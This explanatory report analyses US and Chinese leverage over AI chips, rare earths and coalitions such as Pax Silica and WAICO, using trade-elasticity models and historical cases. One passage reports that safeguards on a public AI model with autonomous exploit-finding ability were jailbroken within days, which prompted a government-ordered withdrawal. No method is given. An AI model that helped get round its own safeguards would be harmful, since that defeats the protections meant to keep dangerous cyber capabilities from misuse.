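*Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a paper on chokepoints in the AI supply chain, argues that control of the inputs to a general-purpose technology is a lasting form of power that tends to entrench itself. Farrell and Newman would agree about the short and medium term, so the disagreement is mostly about how soon a determined customer can build a substitute.

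*Indirect Geoeconomic Influence* (2026) argues that Farrell and Newman explain how a state can apply pressure, but not how that pressure acts through the target's economy and politics to change its government's policy. For example, a chip ban could badly hurt Alibaba without persuading Xi Jinping to change course.

### What limits a threat

Clayton, Maggiori and Schreger (2026) model the same idea in *A Theory of Economic Coercion and Fragmentation*. A dominant country, the "hegemon", tells foreign companies to do something costly or lose access to its products. The companies refuse if complying would cost them more than doing as well as they can without those products.

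Suppose an Indonesian cloud company makes $100 million a year with American chips and would make $70 million without them. Washington can then ask for concessions worth up to $30 million a year. If Indonesia subsidises an alternative that would let the company make $90 million, that limit falls to $10 million, even if the company never uses the alternative.

The hegemon can increase its power by making its own products more attractive or by making the alternatives worse, and American policy does both. Cheap loans for AI packages improve the American offer, while the promise Washington obtained from the Emirates not to switch to Chinese technology leaves them worse off if they refuse it.

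Other countries respond by protecting themselves, and in the model they protect themselves too much. Many products become more useful as more countries adopt them, so each country that leaves makes the product worse for those that stay. Governments ignore that loss when they decide to subsidise a domestic substitute. In the simplest version of the model, which describes payment systems, every country breaks with the hegemon completely, and all of them end up poorer than if nobody had threatened anyone.

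The hegemon can avoid this outcome by committing itself, for example through an international organisation, to take only part of what its customers gain from access. More of them will then stay, and its power will increase. A believable guarantee of American AI supply could therefore be worth more to Washington than another threat. But a guarantee is believable only if it would be hard to break, and American chip rules have changed several times since January 2025.

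### What it costs to lose a supplier

Clayton and colleagues measure power with a formula common in trade economics. They assume that a buyer combines products from several suppliers, and that σ (sigma) measures how easily one product can replace another. If one supplier's price rises by 1% relative to the others', the buyer reduces purchases from that supplier by about σ% relative to the rest. A high σ means the products are nearly interchangeable.

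The buyer's cost index is the lowest cost of getting one unit of useful product from the best available mix. To calculate it, economists add up one term for each supplier and raise the sum to the power −1/(σ−1). Each supplier's fraction of the sum equals its share of the buyer's spending, w. If that supplier disappears, only 1−w of the sum is left, so the cost index is multiplied by

(1−w)^(−1/(σ−1))

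If the elasticity of substitution (σ) is 5, losing a supplier that accounts for 80% of spending raises the buyer's costs by about 50%, because 0.2^(−1/4) ≈ 1.5.

| Lost supplier's share of spending | Rise in costs, σ = 2 | Rise in costs, σ = 5 | Rise in costs, σ = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 1,900% | 111% | 39% |
| 80% | 400% | 50% | 20% |
| 50% | 100% | 19% | 8% |
| 34% | 52% | 11% | 5% |

Nobody has measured σ for AI accelerators, so these values are only illustrations. Clayton and colleagues use 6 for goods in general and 1.78 for financial services, which are much harder to replace.

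A supplier's power rises steeply as it approaches complete control. At σ = 5, when a supplier's share falls from 95% to 85%, the harm it can threaten drops from 111% to 61%. A fall from 50% to 40% reduces that harm only from 19% to 14%. Edward Fishman, a former American sanctions official, similarly writes from experience that controlling a chokepoint takes a near monopoly, such as Nvidia's share of more than 85% of the AI chip market or China's 90% of rare-earth refining.

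A small competitor can therefore greatly reduce a hegemon's leverage without gaining much of its own. If Huawei's share of Saudi Arabia's accelerators grew from 5% to 15% at Nvidia's expense, Washington would lose nearly half its power to raise Saudi costs, but China could raise them by only 4% by withdrawing Huawei's chips. A government can protect itself fairly cheaply by keeping a second supplier in business, without giving up American technology. The main obstacle at present is Huawei's lack of chips to export.

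Nvidia's share of the Chinese market has reportedly fallen from about 95% to 34%. If both figures measured spending, the harm from a complete cutoff would have fallen from 111% to 11%. That probably exaggerates the change, because Chinese developers still prefer Nvidia for training their most advanced models, where substitutes are worst and σ is presumably lowest. The 11% figure also leaves out the harm the controls have already done, since companies that switched to Huawei get less computing for their money.

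The formula has other limits. It covers only the cost of the products themselves, so if chips are half the cost of a data centre, a 50% rise in the cost of chips makes the data centre 25% more expensive. It also assumes that the remaining suppliers can sell as much as anyone wants at the same price. Huawei can't, because it doesn't have enough memory chips, so the main problem for a country that lost Nvidia tomorrow would be getting enough chips at any price.

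### Why the harm shrinks with time

Just after a cutoff, σ is low because engineers have written their code for the old supplier's chips, other manufacturers have sold their output in advance, and nobody has tested the alternatives on important work. σ rises over the next year or two as developers rewrite the code and find ways to need fewer chips. After five or ten years, new factories may be running. For a supplier with an 80% share, a cutoff that would raise costs fivefold at σ = 2 would raise them by only a fifth at σ = 10.

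Trade data show a similar but smaller change. *The Long and Short (Run) of Trade Elasticities* (Boehm, Levchenko and Pandalai-Nayar, 2023) estimates how imports respond to changes in tariffs. Its estimates correspond to a σ of about 1.76 after one year and about 3 in the long run, after seven to ten years. With those values, the harm from losing a supplier with half the market would shrink from about 150% to about 40%. These are averages over many goods, most of them much easier to make than an AI accelerator. Clayton and colleagues don't resolve the matter, because their measure describes the medium run and they leave the time needed to build new capacity to later research.

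AI chips also improve faster than most goods. If a Chinese chip matched Nvidia's H200 in 2029, buyers would compare it with whatever Nvidia was selling by then, not with the H200. American leverage could therefore last even as Chinese chips got better, as long as American chips improved at least as fast.

### China's hold on rare earths

China has the same kind of leverage over the United States in minerals. Global Rift's *Why the West Can't Quit China's Rare Earths* (2026) cites International Energy Agency figures that put China's share at about 60% of the mining of magnet rare earths, about 91% of their refining and about 94% of the production of sintered permanent magnets, the type used in electric motors and guided missiles. In April 2025 China began requiring export licences for seven of the heavier rare earths.

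The worldwide licence rule that Beijing announced on 9 October 2025 went much further. MOFCOM's *Ministry of Commerce Notice 2025 No. 61* (2025) set the 0.1% threshold by value, so a German manufacturer could have needed Beijing's permission to send Texas a $1,000 motor containing a dollar's worth of Chinese dysprosium. The notice also covered materials for coating chips and items that foreign companies made with Chinese rare-earth technology.

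The notice resembles American chip controls in several ways. It claims authority over foreign products because of their Chinese content, refuses exports for military use in principle, and promises case-by-case review of exports for making logic chips at 14 nanometres or below and for developing AI with potential military uses. Exporters would also have had to tell the next buyer what percentage of a product's value came from controlled Chinese rare earths. Together with the licence applications, this could have given Beijing a detailed picture of who uses its materials, in addition to the power to block their supply.

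Farrell sees this as a change in how Beijing uses its power. China had controlled these minerals for years, but its threats to other countries had been implicit and indirect, rather than published rules that applied worldwide.

The threat brought quick results. Trump and Xi met in Busan, South Korea, at the end of October, and China suspended the new rules until 10 November 2026. In return, Washington suspended its Affiliates Rule, which had extended its export restrictions on listed Chinese companies to businesses they owned (Jones Day, 2025). According to the White House account in Fortune (2025), Washington also paused some tariffs and dropped a planned 100% tariff on Chinese goods. Trump had threatened that tariff in response to the October rules, so dropping it mostly restored the earlier position. Suspending the Affiliates Rule was a more substantial concession, because Washington had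 issued it before China acted.

China suspended the requirement for foreign exporters before it was due to take effect on 1 December 2025, so nobody has seen whether Beijing could enforce it. The suspension did not cover the April licences, according to the law firm Pillsbury, and they still apply.

On 9 November 2026, a day before its one-year suspension of new rare earth controls was due to end, China extended it by just two months, to 10 January 2027, keeping the option to impose the controls (AsiaOne's *China extends suspension of new rare earth controls until January* (2026)). Two weeks later it also extended the suspension of its ban on selling gallium, germanium and antimony to the United States, until 27 January, while continuing to forbid sales to the American military (Global Times' *China extends suspension of dual-use item export control on strategic metals* (2026)).

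Trump and Xi met again in Shenzhen in November but reached no new agreement on rare earths or advanced technology, according to EconoTimes' *Trump-Xi-Putin Shenzhen Summit Leaves Tariffs And Chip Controls Unresolved* (2026). Washington's new licence rule for overseas data centres took effect the same week. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) list new American curbs on AI chips among the main dangers to the truce. China's hold on minerals led Washington to suspend one export control in 2025 but didn't stop it from adding another a year later.

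Dependence on Chinese magnets may still have stopped Washington from doing more. Testing this would mean comparing what the United States did with what it would have done if it had its own magnets, which nobody can observe. The same difficulty applies to measuring American leverage over China.

Substitutes for Chinese rare earths are coming slowly. Yttrium oxide, which is used in coatings for jet engines, cost about $1,650 a kilogram in North America in mid-November 2026, roughly 185 times the Chinese price. *Can price floors fund rare earth projects beyond China?* (2026) explains why new producers hesitate even at such prices. A refinery takes years to build, and today's price is a poor guide to what it will earn when it opens, so lenders want a long contract with a guaranteed minimum price. The Pentagon has given MP Materials, which runs the Mountain Pass mine in California, a ten-year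 contract with a minimum of $110 a kilogram. The analysis comes from Sprott, an investment firm that would gain from such contracts, but the industry's history supports it.

China's leverage over rare-earth magnets could weaken a good deal before its market share falls much. According to Global Rift, the plants companies plan to build outside China would together meet well under a fifth of world demand in 2035. But if China's share fell from 94% to 85%, the formula implies that the harm from a cutoff would fall from 102% to 61% at σ = 5. China also uses many of the world's magnets itself, so the new plants could meet a larger share of demand elsewhere.

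### American satellites after 1999

Older restrictions give a better idea of how long leverage lasts, because their effects have had time to appear. One began with an accident in February 1996, when a Chinese rocket carrying an American-built satellite crashed just after take-off. American engineers helped investigate, and a congressional committee later concluded that the engineers had passed on knowledge that could improve China's missiles.

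Congress responded in its defence act for 1999 by moving commercial communications satellites to the State Department's munitions list, whose export rules are much stricter than the Commerce Department's. From March 1999, even a European satellite needed American permission if it contained parts on that list, and the US government would not allow launches from China.

The rule kept American satellites off Chinese rockets and deprived China's launch industry of most of its Western business for several years. It didn't stop the Chinese space programme, which put an astronaut into orbit in 2003. It also gave European manufacturers a market for satellites without the restricted American parts. The French company Alcatel designed such satellites, and Chinese rockets were launching them by the mid-2000s.

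*The effects of export control on the space industry* (Ryan Zelnio, 2006) estimates that American manufacturers had about 83% of the commercial satellite market before the change and about 50% afterwards. The rule may not have caused all of that decline, because demand for satellites collapsed when the telecoms boom ended around 2001, and European companies were merging into stronger competitors.

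The supposedly American-free substitute also contained American parts. In 2013, the State Department penalised an American supplier, Aeroflex, over restricted components that had ended up in the satellites, and Alcatel's successor stopped offering the satellites. By then, the Defense and State Departments had told Congress that most communications satellites didn't need to be on the munitions list. Those satellites came off the list in 2014, but the ban on exporting them to China remained.

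Alcatel had a much easier task than Huawei has. It was already a leading satellite manufacturer and had to replace a limited number of parts in products it built a few at a time. Huawei needs millions of chips, along with the factories and machines to make them.

ASML and Tokyo Electron are a closer comparison. If the Senate's version of the MATCH Act became law, they would have the same reason as Alcatel to design American parts out of their products. They might find this difficult, but they have more engineers and money for it than Alcatel's satellite business did.

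### American uranium after 1974

Outside the communist countries, almost every power reactor that needed enriched uranium in the early 1970s got it from three plants in the United States. Washington used this position to make customers accept safeguards against building nuclear weapons. In mid-1974, the US Atomic Energy Commission stopped signing new contracts because it had already promised all the plants' capacity.

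The commission wasn't trying to coerce anyone, so the episode helps separate the effects of unreliable supply from those of hostility. Friendly countries still reacted strongly. In 1975, Brazil agreed to buy reactors from West Germany, along with the technology to enrich uranium and extract plutonium from used fuel. Washington had especially wanted to keep that technology from spreading.

Europe had already begun to protect itself by developing its own enrichment capacity. Britain, West Germany and the Netherlands agreed in 1970 to develop enrichment together in a venture called Urenco, and France founded Eurodif with several partners in 1973. The American announcement helped to justify the expense. Urenco opened its first commercial plants in the later 1970s. Eurodif's plant began production in 1979 and at full capacity used the electricity output of about three large nuclear reactors. The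 Soviet Union also sold enrichment to Western Europe throughout the decade.

Congress imposed stricter conditions on customers in 1978, but by then many of them could buy elsewhere. By the mid-1980s, the United States had lost roughly half of the non-communist market for uranium enrichment. The last of its three original enrichment plants closed in 2013. In the early 2020s, American power companies were buying about a quarter of their enrichment from Russia, until Congress banned imports of Russian uranium in 2024.

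Europe took five to ten years to escape a near-complete American monopoly on enriched uranium, starting before the cutoff and with governments paying much of the cost. China is making a similar effort in chips with more money. But Britain and France already knew how to enrich uranium from making their own nuclear weapons. Enriched uranium from a French plant is also as good as the American kind, and it will be just as useful in ten years. A new chip factory has to match products that improve every year, so a plant that would have been impressive in 2022 may be making second-rate accelerators by the time it opens.

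The uranium case is more worrying for Washington's relations with its partners than for its attempt to hold China back. Brazil and Europe had no conflict with the United States comparable to China's, but they looked for other suppliers because they could no longer rely on getting American fuel. Countries that can't get enough American chips, for whatever reason, may also turn to other suppliers once those suppliers have chips to sell.

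### Chinese rare earths after 2010

China mined about 97% of the world's rare earths in 2010. That July, it cut its export quotas, bringing the total for the year to about 40% below 2009. In September, Japan arrested the captain of a Chinese fishing boat that had collided with Japanese patrol vessels near disputed islands, and traders reported that Chinese shipments of rare earths to Japan had stopped.

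It is unclear whether the embargo led Japan to release the captain on 24 September, although many people concluded that it did. Beijing denied that there was an embargo, and Alastair Iain Johnston, in *How New and Assertive Is China's New Assertiveness?* (2013), found no uniform drop in imports from China in Japanese port data after the collision. Beijing was also applying other pressure at the time, including detaining four Japanese citizens, so rare earths may have had little to do with Japan's decision.

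The wider restrictions pushed prices up, in some cases more than tenfold by the middle of 2011, but prices then fell quickly. Eugene Gholz, in *Rare Earth Elements and National Security* (2014), attributes much of the fall to ordinary market behaviour. Factories redesigned products to use less of the expensive elements, smugglers got around the quotas, and mines outside China increased production. In 2011 Japan invested $250 million in Lynas, an Australian mining company, which began processing ore in Malaysia within about two years. China abolished the quotas in 2015 after losing a case at the World Trade Organization.

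The adjustment was fast but incomplete. As prices fell, the incentive to invest weakened, and Molycorp, the American company that had reopened the Mountain Pass mine, went bankrupt in 2015. China's share of mining has since fallen to about 60%, but it still does about 91% of the refining, so an American company with plenty of ore would still have depended on Chinese refineries. This is why China's threat in October 2025 was so effective. At σ = 5, losing a supplier with 60% of a market raises costs by 26%, and losing one with 91% raises them by 83%.

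American leverage over China may last longest in advanced lithography, a narrow step in the supply chain like rare-earth refining. Chinese companies are replacing Nvidia's chips fairly quickly in their own market, but they still can't replace ASML's most advanced machines. If those machines prove as hard to replace as rare-earth refining, American and allied control over them could outlast Nvidia's dominance by many years.

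The comparison doesn't hold economically, though. Western manufacturers went back to cheap Chinese rare earths as soon as they could, and their governments let them. Beijing has been steering its companies away from American chips even when Washington allows the sales, so Huawei is less likely than Molycorp to lose its customers when the foreign product becomes available again. Molycorp knew how to refine rare earths but went bankrupt because it couldn't do so profitably, whereas China's chip industry has the customers and the subsidies but still has to learn how to build chipmaking machines.

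## Whether partner governments stay in an American coalition

The most durable American chokepoint is probably advanced lithography, which the Dutch control. The United States can keep its position in the supply chain only while the Dutch, Taiwanese, South Korean and other partner governments cooperate. Its main attempt to organise them is Pax Silica, a non-binding declaration from December 2025.

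### What the members have promised

The *Pax Silica Declaration* is two pages long and commits the governments that sign it to very little. They "encourage", "seek", "support" and "intend". They come closest to an obligation when they promise to "endeavor to provide access to trusted partners" to the full range of AI technology. They favour closer cooperation on investment security, dumping and protecting sensitive technology, and want to build trusted cables and data centres. The declaration creates no secretariat, budget or court, and does not forbid members from joining a rival group.

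The Pax Silica declaration doesn't name China either. The signatories speak of "reducing excessive dependencies", which American officials apply to Chinese minerals and factories. A European minister could use the same words to justify buying less from American cloud companies. The EU signed on 25 June 2026, shortly after the European Commission adopted a "Technological Sovereignty Package" that includes a second Chips Act. The Commission's *Commission signs Pax Silica declaration* (2026) presents the signature as a contribution to the EU's technological sovereignty.

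Pax Silica grew quickly, probably in part because joining required so little. Qatar and the United Arab Emirates became the eighth and ninth signatories, according to the Hudson Institute (2026), and India and the Philippines followed in the next few months. Ten more countries joined in one week of June, according to MLex's *US publishes list of nations signing Pax Silica AI declaration* (2026), and by August there were 25 signatories. Members had different ideas of what they were joining. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) recalls that the Indian press treated Pax Silica as a semiconductor pact and that others saw a "club" whose insiders could enforce chokepoints, while the State Department always described it as more about AI.

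A wider group of 35 countries signed a separate AI Opportunity Statement in June. They agreed to favor pro-growth policies over strict AI regulation. They also agreed to a "common purpose" with the United States, which the State Department treats as symbolic.

The first construction project is a 16.2 km² industrial zone in New Clark City, north of Manila. The Australian Institute of International Affairs' *Dissecting the “Pax” in Pax Silica and Manila’s Opportunity* cites estimates from a Philippine Senate hearing in August that the zone would bring 200,000 direct jobs and about $70 billion of investment over ten years. That would average about $7 billion a year, compared with the roughly $9 billion of foreign direct investment the Philippines attracted in 2024. *US, Allies Sign AI Pact In SF as Tens of Thousands Protest* (Maxwell, 2026) describes large protests against the zone in November.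 The Philippines will elect a new president in 2028, well before the ten years are over.

The United States has been slower to deliver money than to announce it. In March the State Department said it intended to put $250 million into a Pax Silica Fund, and in August it invited bids for a $50 million system to verify cargo, starting in Panama. Bureaucracy Times' *Ten Nations Agree to Secure AI Supply Chains as Questions Remain* (2026) could not establish from public records how much of the fund Congress had appropriated or the department had spent. The two sums total $300 million, about what the five largest American builders of AI infrastructure planned to spend every four hours in 2026.

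On 15 November the seven founders, Qatar, the UAE and India signed a second document, the San Francisco Declaration. They agreed on common definitions of sensitive technology and critical infrastructure and proposed five working groups on subjects such as supply-chain cooperation and technology security. Radar Digital's *U.S. and nine countries sign agreement on AI security* (2026) points out that they accepted no new tariffs, trade bans or treaty obligations. The State Department had called the meeting a "Founders Retreat", so the absence of the EU, the Philippines and Kazakhstan may mean only that nobody asked them to sign. Chinese state media were still scathing, and Science and Technology Daily's *San Francisco Declaration Can't Stop the Trend of AI Cooperation* (2026) called the ten governments an "exclusive small circle".

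### The letter asking partners to choose

By then the State Department had considered making membership more demanding. In August Reuters obtained the department's draft letter to the 35 signatories of the AI Opportunity Statement. *US to warn partners they cannot join AI coalition*, in The Jerusalem Post, reproduces part of the letter. In it, the department described signing Pax Silica as a commitment incompatible with belonging to "duplicative initiatives whose expectations conflict with our own". The draft did not name China, but Beijing had launched such an initiative a month earlier.

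Stanciuc (2026), in *The US is about to tell 35 countries to choose*, sees the letter as an attempt to make up for the framework's lack of binding terms. A letter may not be enough, because the governments that signed the declaration never promised to stay out of other groups, and the department would be adding that condition after they had joined.

The department apparently hasn't sent the letter. The draft was undated, and the department refused to comment on it. *Kazakhstan Turns Its Dual AI Partnerships Into Regional Security Agenda* (Alekeyev, 2026), an opinion article of 9 November, still described the letter as unsent, though this may repeat the August report. No government is publicly known to have replied. The Chinese embassy in Washington said that politicising trade and technology would only hold back AI.

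It is also unclear what a country would lose by being expelled. Members get access to shared investment opportunities but not to chips, which the Commerce Department decides on country by country. Singapore signed the San Francisco Declaration four days before the new American licence requirement for chips sent there took effect. Qatar signed on the same day as Singapore and had its own chip agreement with Washington about a week later. A government's own negotiations with the Commerce Department are therefore a better guide to how Washington will treat it than its membership of Pax Silica.

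### What China offers

The rival group is the World AI Cooperation Organisation, or WAICO. Premier Li Qiang proposed it in July 2025, saying China was willing to share its experience and products, especially with developing countries. Representatives of 29 countries signed the founding agreement in Shanghai on 16 July 2026, and it had 38 signatories by mid-August, according to Stanciuc's *China’s AI alliance keeps growing, just as Washington tells countries to choose* (2026).

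Chinese officials say WAICO is meant to keep AI from becoming the property of a few countries. Xi Jinping told the accompanying summit that AI development should be "a symphony of international cooperation" rather than a solo performance. The principle behind this is "digital sovereignty". In a position paper for a United Nations meeting that month, China argued that every country has the right to choose its own path in digital technology and that others should respect that choice. Xi has also promoted Chinese open-weight models, which fit this message because a government can run them without anyone's permission.

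Many governments want what WAICO offers. Before an international dialogue on AI governance in 2026, the organisers collected more than 1,500 written submissions. Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports that governments were the only group to rank capacity-building (help with needs such as skills and infrastructure) first. Most other groups put safety first. The American statement about avoiding strict regulation addresses neither concern, although the American export packages might help with capacity-building.

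Beijing's conduct fits the principle of digital sovereignty less well. Its rare-earth rule of October 2025, since suspended, would have required manufacturers in other countries to apply for Chinese licences. Beijing is also considering limits on foreign access to some of China's leading AI models, according to the Reuters report on the draft letter. Under such limits, governments would keep the models they had already downloaded but might not get later ones.

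Kazakhstan is the only country known to have joined both Pax Silica and WAICO. It signed the Pax Silica declaration on 25 June, the first Central Asian country to do so. The Times of Central Asia's *Kazakhstan’s Role in Pax Silica After WAICO* (2026) confirms that it also signed WAICO's founding agreement. Kazakhstan has large reserves of critical minerals and a long border with China. Since the 1990s its governments have followed what they call a "multi-vector" foreign policy of staying on working terms with every major power.

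Kazakhstan applies the same policy to the technology. It launched its national language model, AlemLLM, with the Chinese company 01.AI, and bought OpenAI licences for teachers across the country. Alekeyev thinks the government offers Washington a place to promote American rules for AI and gives Beijing another member for its organisation. Washington's displeasure is publicly known in Kazakhstan, where Radio Azattyq's *Pax Silica или WAICO* asked whether the country could keep ties with both sides. The government has not commented publicly on the letter and continues to work with both.

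*WAICO confronts Pax Silica* (Shkurti Özdemir, 2026) argues that such countries do not have to choose, because the two groups recruit from "different levels of the same supply chain". This helps explain why only one country belongs to both. Most of Pax Silica's members make advanced technology or have money to invest in it, while WAICO appeals to countries that want help using it. Countries with minerals are the exception, because both groups want them.

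Demanding that countries leave WAICO could put the United States' access to minerals at risk. The Atlantic Council warns that Pax Silica's members still depend on outside countries for minerals because Australia and India cannot supply enough by themselves. It recommends paying for refineries in the countries that have the ore. If Washington tells those countries to leave WAICO first, some may prefer to sell to China, which already has refineries.

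### The withdrawal of two American models

In June 2026, America's partners gained a more practical reason to keep their options open. Anthropic had just released Fable 5, a public version of its Mythos model. Mythos can find and exploit unknown software flaws by itself, so Anthropic gave Fable 5 heavy safeguards. Within days somebody found a jailbreak, a way around them. On 12 June the Commerce Department used its export-control powers to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models. They came back on 1 July, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

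Export controls normally apply to foreigners, but this shutdown affected all users of Fable 5, according to Rhodium Group. It lasted 19 days. A bank that had built its fraud checks on the model would have had to switch to a weaker one with almost no warning, without knowing when Fable 5 would return.

Washington had a serious safety reason and was not trying to pressure any ally. But customers had also reacted strongly to the American uranium shortage of 1974, when nobody was threatening them. Foreign governments learned in June that an American official could switch off a service their hospitals or tax offices relied on, for reasons that might have nothing to do with their own behaviour. The president's executive order that month on early government access to new models expressly disclaimed any licensing requirement. But after the withdrawal, and after OpenAI had limited the release of another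 model at the government's request, one analysis concluded that a licensing system existed in practice.

Rhodium Group describes a backlash from companies and middle powers. More of them came to see closed American models as overpriced, a possible threat to their intellectual property, and something they could lose at any moment. Open-weight models benefited because nobody can revoke access to them. Rhodium sees customers using the best closed models for long and difficult work, cheap open-weight models for routine tasks, and their own computers for anything confidential. Because most of the best open-weight models are Chinese, the episode also strengthened calls for good American ones.

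The withdrawal probably accelerated this shift, but it didn't start it. Chinese models had overtaken American ones in downloads a year earlier, and their low price was reason enough for companies such as Coinbase to use them. The EU had also been working on its sovereignty package long before June.

The withdrawal also didn't stop governments from signing American declarations. The EU and Kazakhstan joined Pax Silica on 25 June, when the two models had been unavailable for almost two weeks, and Combs reports that the 35 countries signed the AI Opportunity Statement the same day. These governments were more likely hedging while they signed than unworried, since neither document prevented them from building up alternatives.

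Open-weight models give a government only part of what it needs for sovereign AI, meaning AI it can run on terms that no foreign company or state can revoke. A ministry that runs a Chinese model on its own Nvidia chips still depends on the US government to license replacement chips.

### The United Arab Emirates

The UAE gave up more than most partners to get American technology. Its leading AI company, G42, had used Huawei equipment and owned shares in Chinese technology companies. Under American pressure, G42 agreed to remove the equipment and sold the shares, and Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in the company in April 2024. In its May 2025 AI deal with Washington, the UAE also promised to finance data centres in the United States at least as large as those it would get at home.

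In return, the UAE got a plan for a five-gigawatt data-centre campus in Abu Dhabi, one of the largest in the world. The Commerce Department approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips for G42 only in November 2025, half a year after the deal. Even this was considerably better than the UAE's treatment under the Biden administration's diffusion rule.

The Emirates kept their ties outside the American coalition. They joined the BRICS group, which includes China and Russia, in 2024. Huawei has long supplied their phone networks, and in 2021 they suspended talks on buying American F-35 fighters partly because of American conditions about Huawei's role in those networks. In September 2025 G42 and an Abu Dhabi university released K2 Think, an open reasoning model they built on Alibaba's Qwen.

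The UAE thus broke with China over AI hardware, where Washington could offer something much better, and kept Chinese suppliers where it couldn't, roughly as the theory of leverage predicts. This suggests that the promise not to switch to Chinese technology will be easy to keep as long as Nvidia's chips are better than Huawei's, but might be hard to enforce after that.

### Malaysia and Huawei's chips

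Malaysia briefly appeared closer to buying Chinese accelerators. On 19 May 2025 a deputy minister, Teo Nie Ching, announced that the country would run a national AI project on Huawei's Ascend chips and have 3,000 of them in place by 2026. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, cited this as proof that China was already exporting its AI. The next day Teo's office withdrew the remarks about Huawei, the trade ministry said the project was a private one, and Huawei said it had sold no Ascend chips in Malaysia.

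Teo's announcement was awkwardly timed for Malaysia. Six days earlier, the Commerce Department had warned companies that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world could break American law, because Huawei had probably made them with American technology. That summer, Bloomberg reported that Huawei was trying again, offering small batches of an older Ascend chip to customers in the UAE, Saudi Arabia and Thailand, but had found no buyers.

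The speed of Malaysia's retraction supports Rhodium Group's view that the threat of American retaliation stopped these sales. But the Gulf states also gave up almost nothing by turning Huawei down, since a few thousand older chips were no substitute for the hundreds of thousands they wanted from Nvidia.

Malaysia has since tried to satisfy Washington without giving up its Chinese business. In July 2025 it began requiring permits to re-export American AI chips, in response to American complaints about smuggling. That October it signed a trade agreement with the United States that included cooperation on export controls. It also became a partner country of BRICS in 2025, and Chinese developers continued to rent computing power in its data centres. The American licence rule of November 2026 threatens that business, and Malaysia received no exemption despite its earlier cooperation.

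### The Netherlands

Dutch export restrictions have contributed more to the American controls than any declaration could. The Netherlands has blocked exports of ASML's most advanced chipmaking machines to China, and in 2023 it began requiring licences for some of the less advanced ones. But it wrote its own rules, and China still accounted for about a third of ASML's sales of new machines in 2025.

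Sources disagree about when the Netherlands joined Pax Silica. The Elcano Royal Institute's *Pax Silica* counts it among the original members, and the Stimson Center's *All-In on AI* (2026) lists it as a signatory by April 2026. The Atlantic Council, writing that spring, said the Dutch attended the first summit but chose not to sign despite repeated American requests. Combs lists the Netherlands as a member in June. The Dutch probably held out for a few months and then signed. ASML's machines stayed out of China throughout, so the controls depended little on the declaration.

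Cooperating with Washington has also brought the Netherlands trouble. In September 2025 the United States announced its Affiliates Rule, which covered Nexperia, a Dutch maker of simple chips for cars, because its Chinese parent was on the American list of restricted companies. The next day the Dutch government took control of Nexperia's major decisions, saying it feared that the owner was moving technology to China. But court documents later showed that American officials had told the Dutch months earlier that Nexperia would probably have to replace its Chinese chief executive to get an exemption.

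China then stopped exports from Nexperia's factory there, which packaged most of the company's chips, and carmakers in Europe and Japan soon warned of shortages. Within weeks, Washington suspended the Affiliates Rule as part of its truce with Beijing. The Dutch suspended their own order on 19 November. They had their own reasons for issuing it, so the United States was only partly responsible for the dispute, but other governments could see that China had punished the Dutch while the United States made a separate deal.

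Elcano argues that Europe bargains badly because it has no common policy on chips, and that this suits the American government, which finds a divided Europe easier to manage. ASML gives the Dutch a strong bargaining position in principle, but they could use it much more effectively if the whole EU threatened to respond to American pressure, for example over the MATCH Act.

### Taiwan

Taiwan is the partner least free to leave the coalition, though it may have the most reason to complain. Its factories make about 90% of the most advanced logic chips, but it has not signed the Pax Silica declaration. Instead, it endorsed its principles in a joint statement with the United States in January 2026. That month, Taiwanese companies committed $250 billion to American chip and AI industries, and Taiwan's government promised another $250 billion in credit to support them.

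The Trump administration wants American factories to meet 40% of the country's demand for advanced chips by the end of the president's term. Taiwanese officials have called moving that much capacity impossible, and by early 2026 TSMC had opened only one of six planned factories in Arizona. Many Taiwanese believe they have a "silicon shield", meaning that the world's need for their chips protects them from a Chinese attack, and they fear that factories in Arizona will weaken it. The Stimson Center finds that American pressure has reduced their trust in the United States. Taiwan will still almost certainly remain a partner, because it relies on American weapons and support against China.

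### Whether partners can match China's scale together

Rhodium Group thinks the United States can't stay ahead without a coalition. Chinese companies have a huge protected market at home and the factories to serve it. That market's large, dependable orders let them spread costs over more units, pay for research and borrow for bigger plants. No Western country can offer its companies orders on that scale, so Rhodium wants the G7+ countries to combine their demand. They would agree on security standards for networks and connected devices that shut out risky Chinese equipment. Allied companies would then have a large market to themselves, and China would have factories it couldn't keep busy.

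The argument for pooling demand is weak for AI accelerators, because less than a fifth of the world's AI compute has gone to countries other than the United States and China. Partners matter there as suppliers. Pooling demand could matter much more for magnets, batteries, telecoms equipment and drones, where Chinese companies have the advantage of scale and the United States buys only part of the world's output.

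India has shown that a large country can redirect demand in this way. After a deadly border clash with Chinese troops in 2020, it kept Huawei and ZTE out of its 5G networks, and Ericsson, Nokia and Samsung won one of the largest telecoms markets in the world. But India acted because of its own dispute with China, years before Pax Silica existed.

Pooling is harder when each government can save money by leaving the work to others. Suppose ten countries each need 1,000 tonnes of magnets a year, and Chinese magnets cost $60 a kilogram. A new plant outside China could charge $70 if all ten bought from it, but would have to charge $100 if only one did. If all ten buy from the plant, each pays $10 million a year more than it would for Chinese magnets. Any one of them could save that $10 million by going back to China, and the plant would lose only a tenth of its sales. If nine do so, the last customer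 pays $40 million a year more than it would for Chinese magnets, and the plant probably closes.

A declaration of intent can't prevent this, because the buyers are mostly private companies that never signed it. Governments would have to change what those companies pay or what they may buy, through tariffs, security standards or guaranteed prices like the one the Pentagon gave MP Materials. Each requires domestic legislation or funding. The working groups set up in San Francisco could help governments coordinate these measures, but the participants haven't agreed on any yet.

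The EU's experience with 5G is discouraging. In January 2020 its members agreed on a "toolbox" of recommended measures, including restrictions on high-risk suppliers, which in practice meant Huawei and ZTE. By June 2023 only 10 of the 27 had used their powers to restrict or exclude such suppliers. EU members had common institutions and a single market, which Pax Silica's members lack.

Cold War export controls are a better precedent for Washington. From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies restricted exports of strategic goods to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom. It had no treaty and worked by unanimous agreement, with each member enforcing the decisions under its own laws. The controls had serious leaks, including the sale in the early 1980s of Japanese and Norwegian machine tools that could help the Soviet Union make quieter submarine propellers. But for more than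 forty years, the members mostly gave up sales they could have made.

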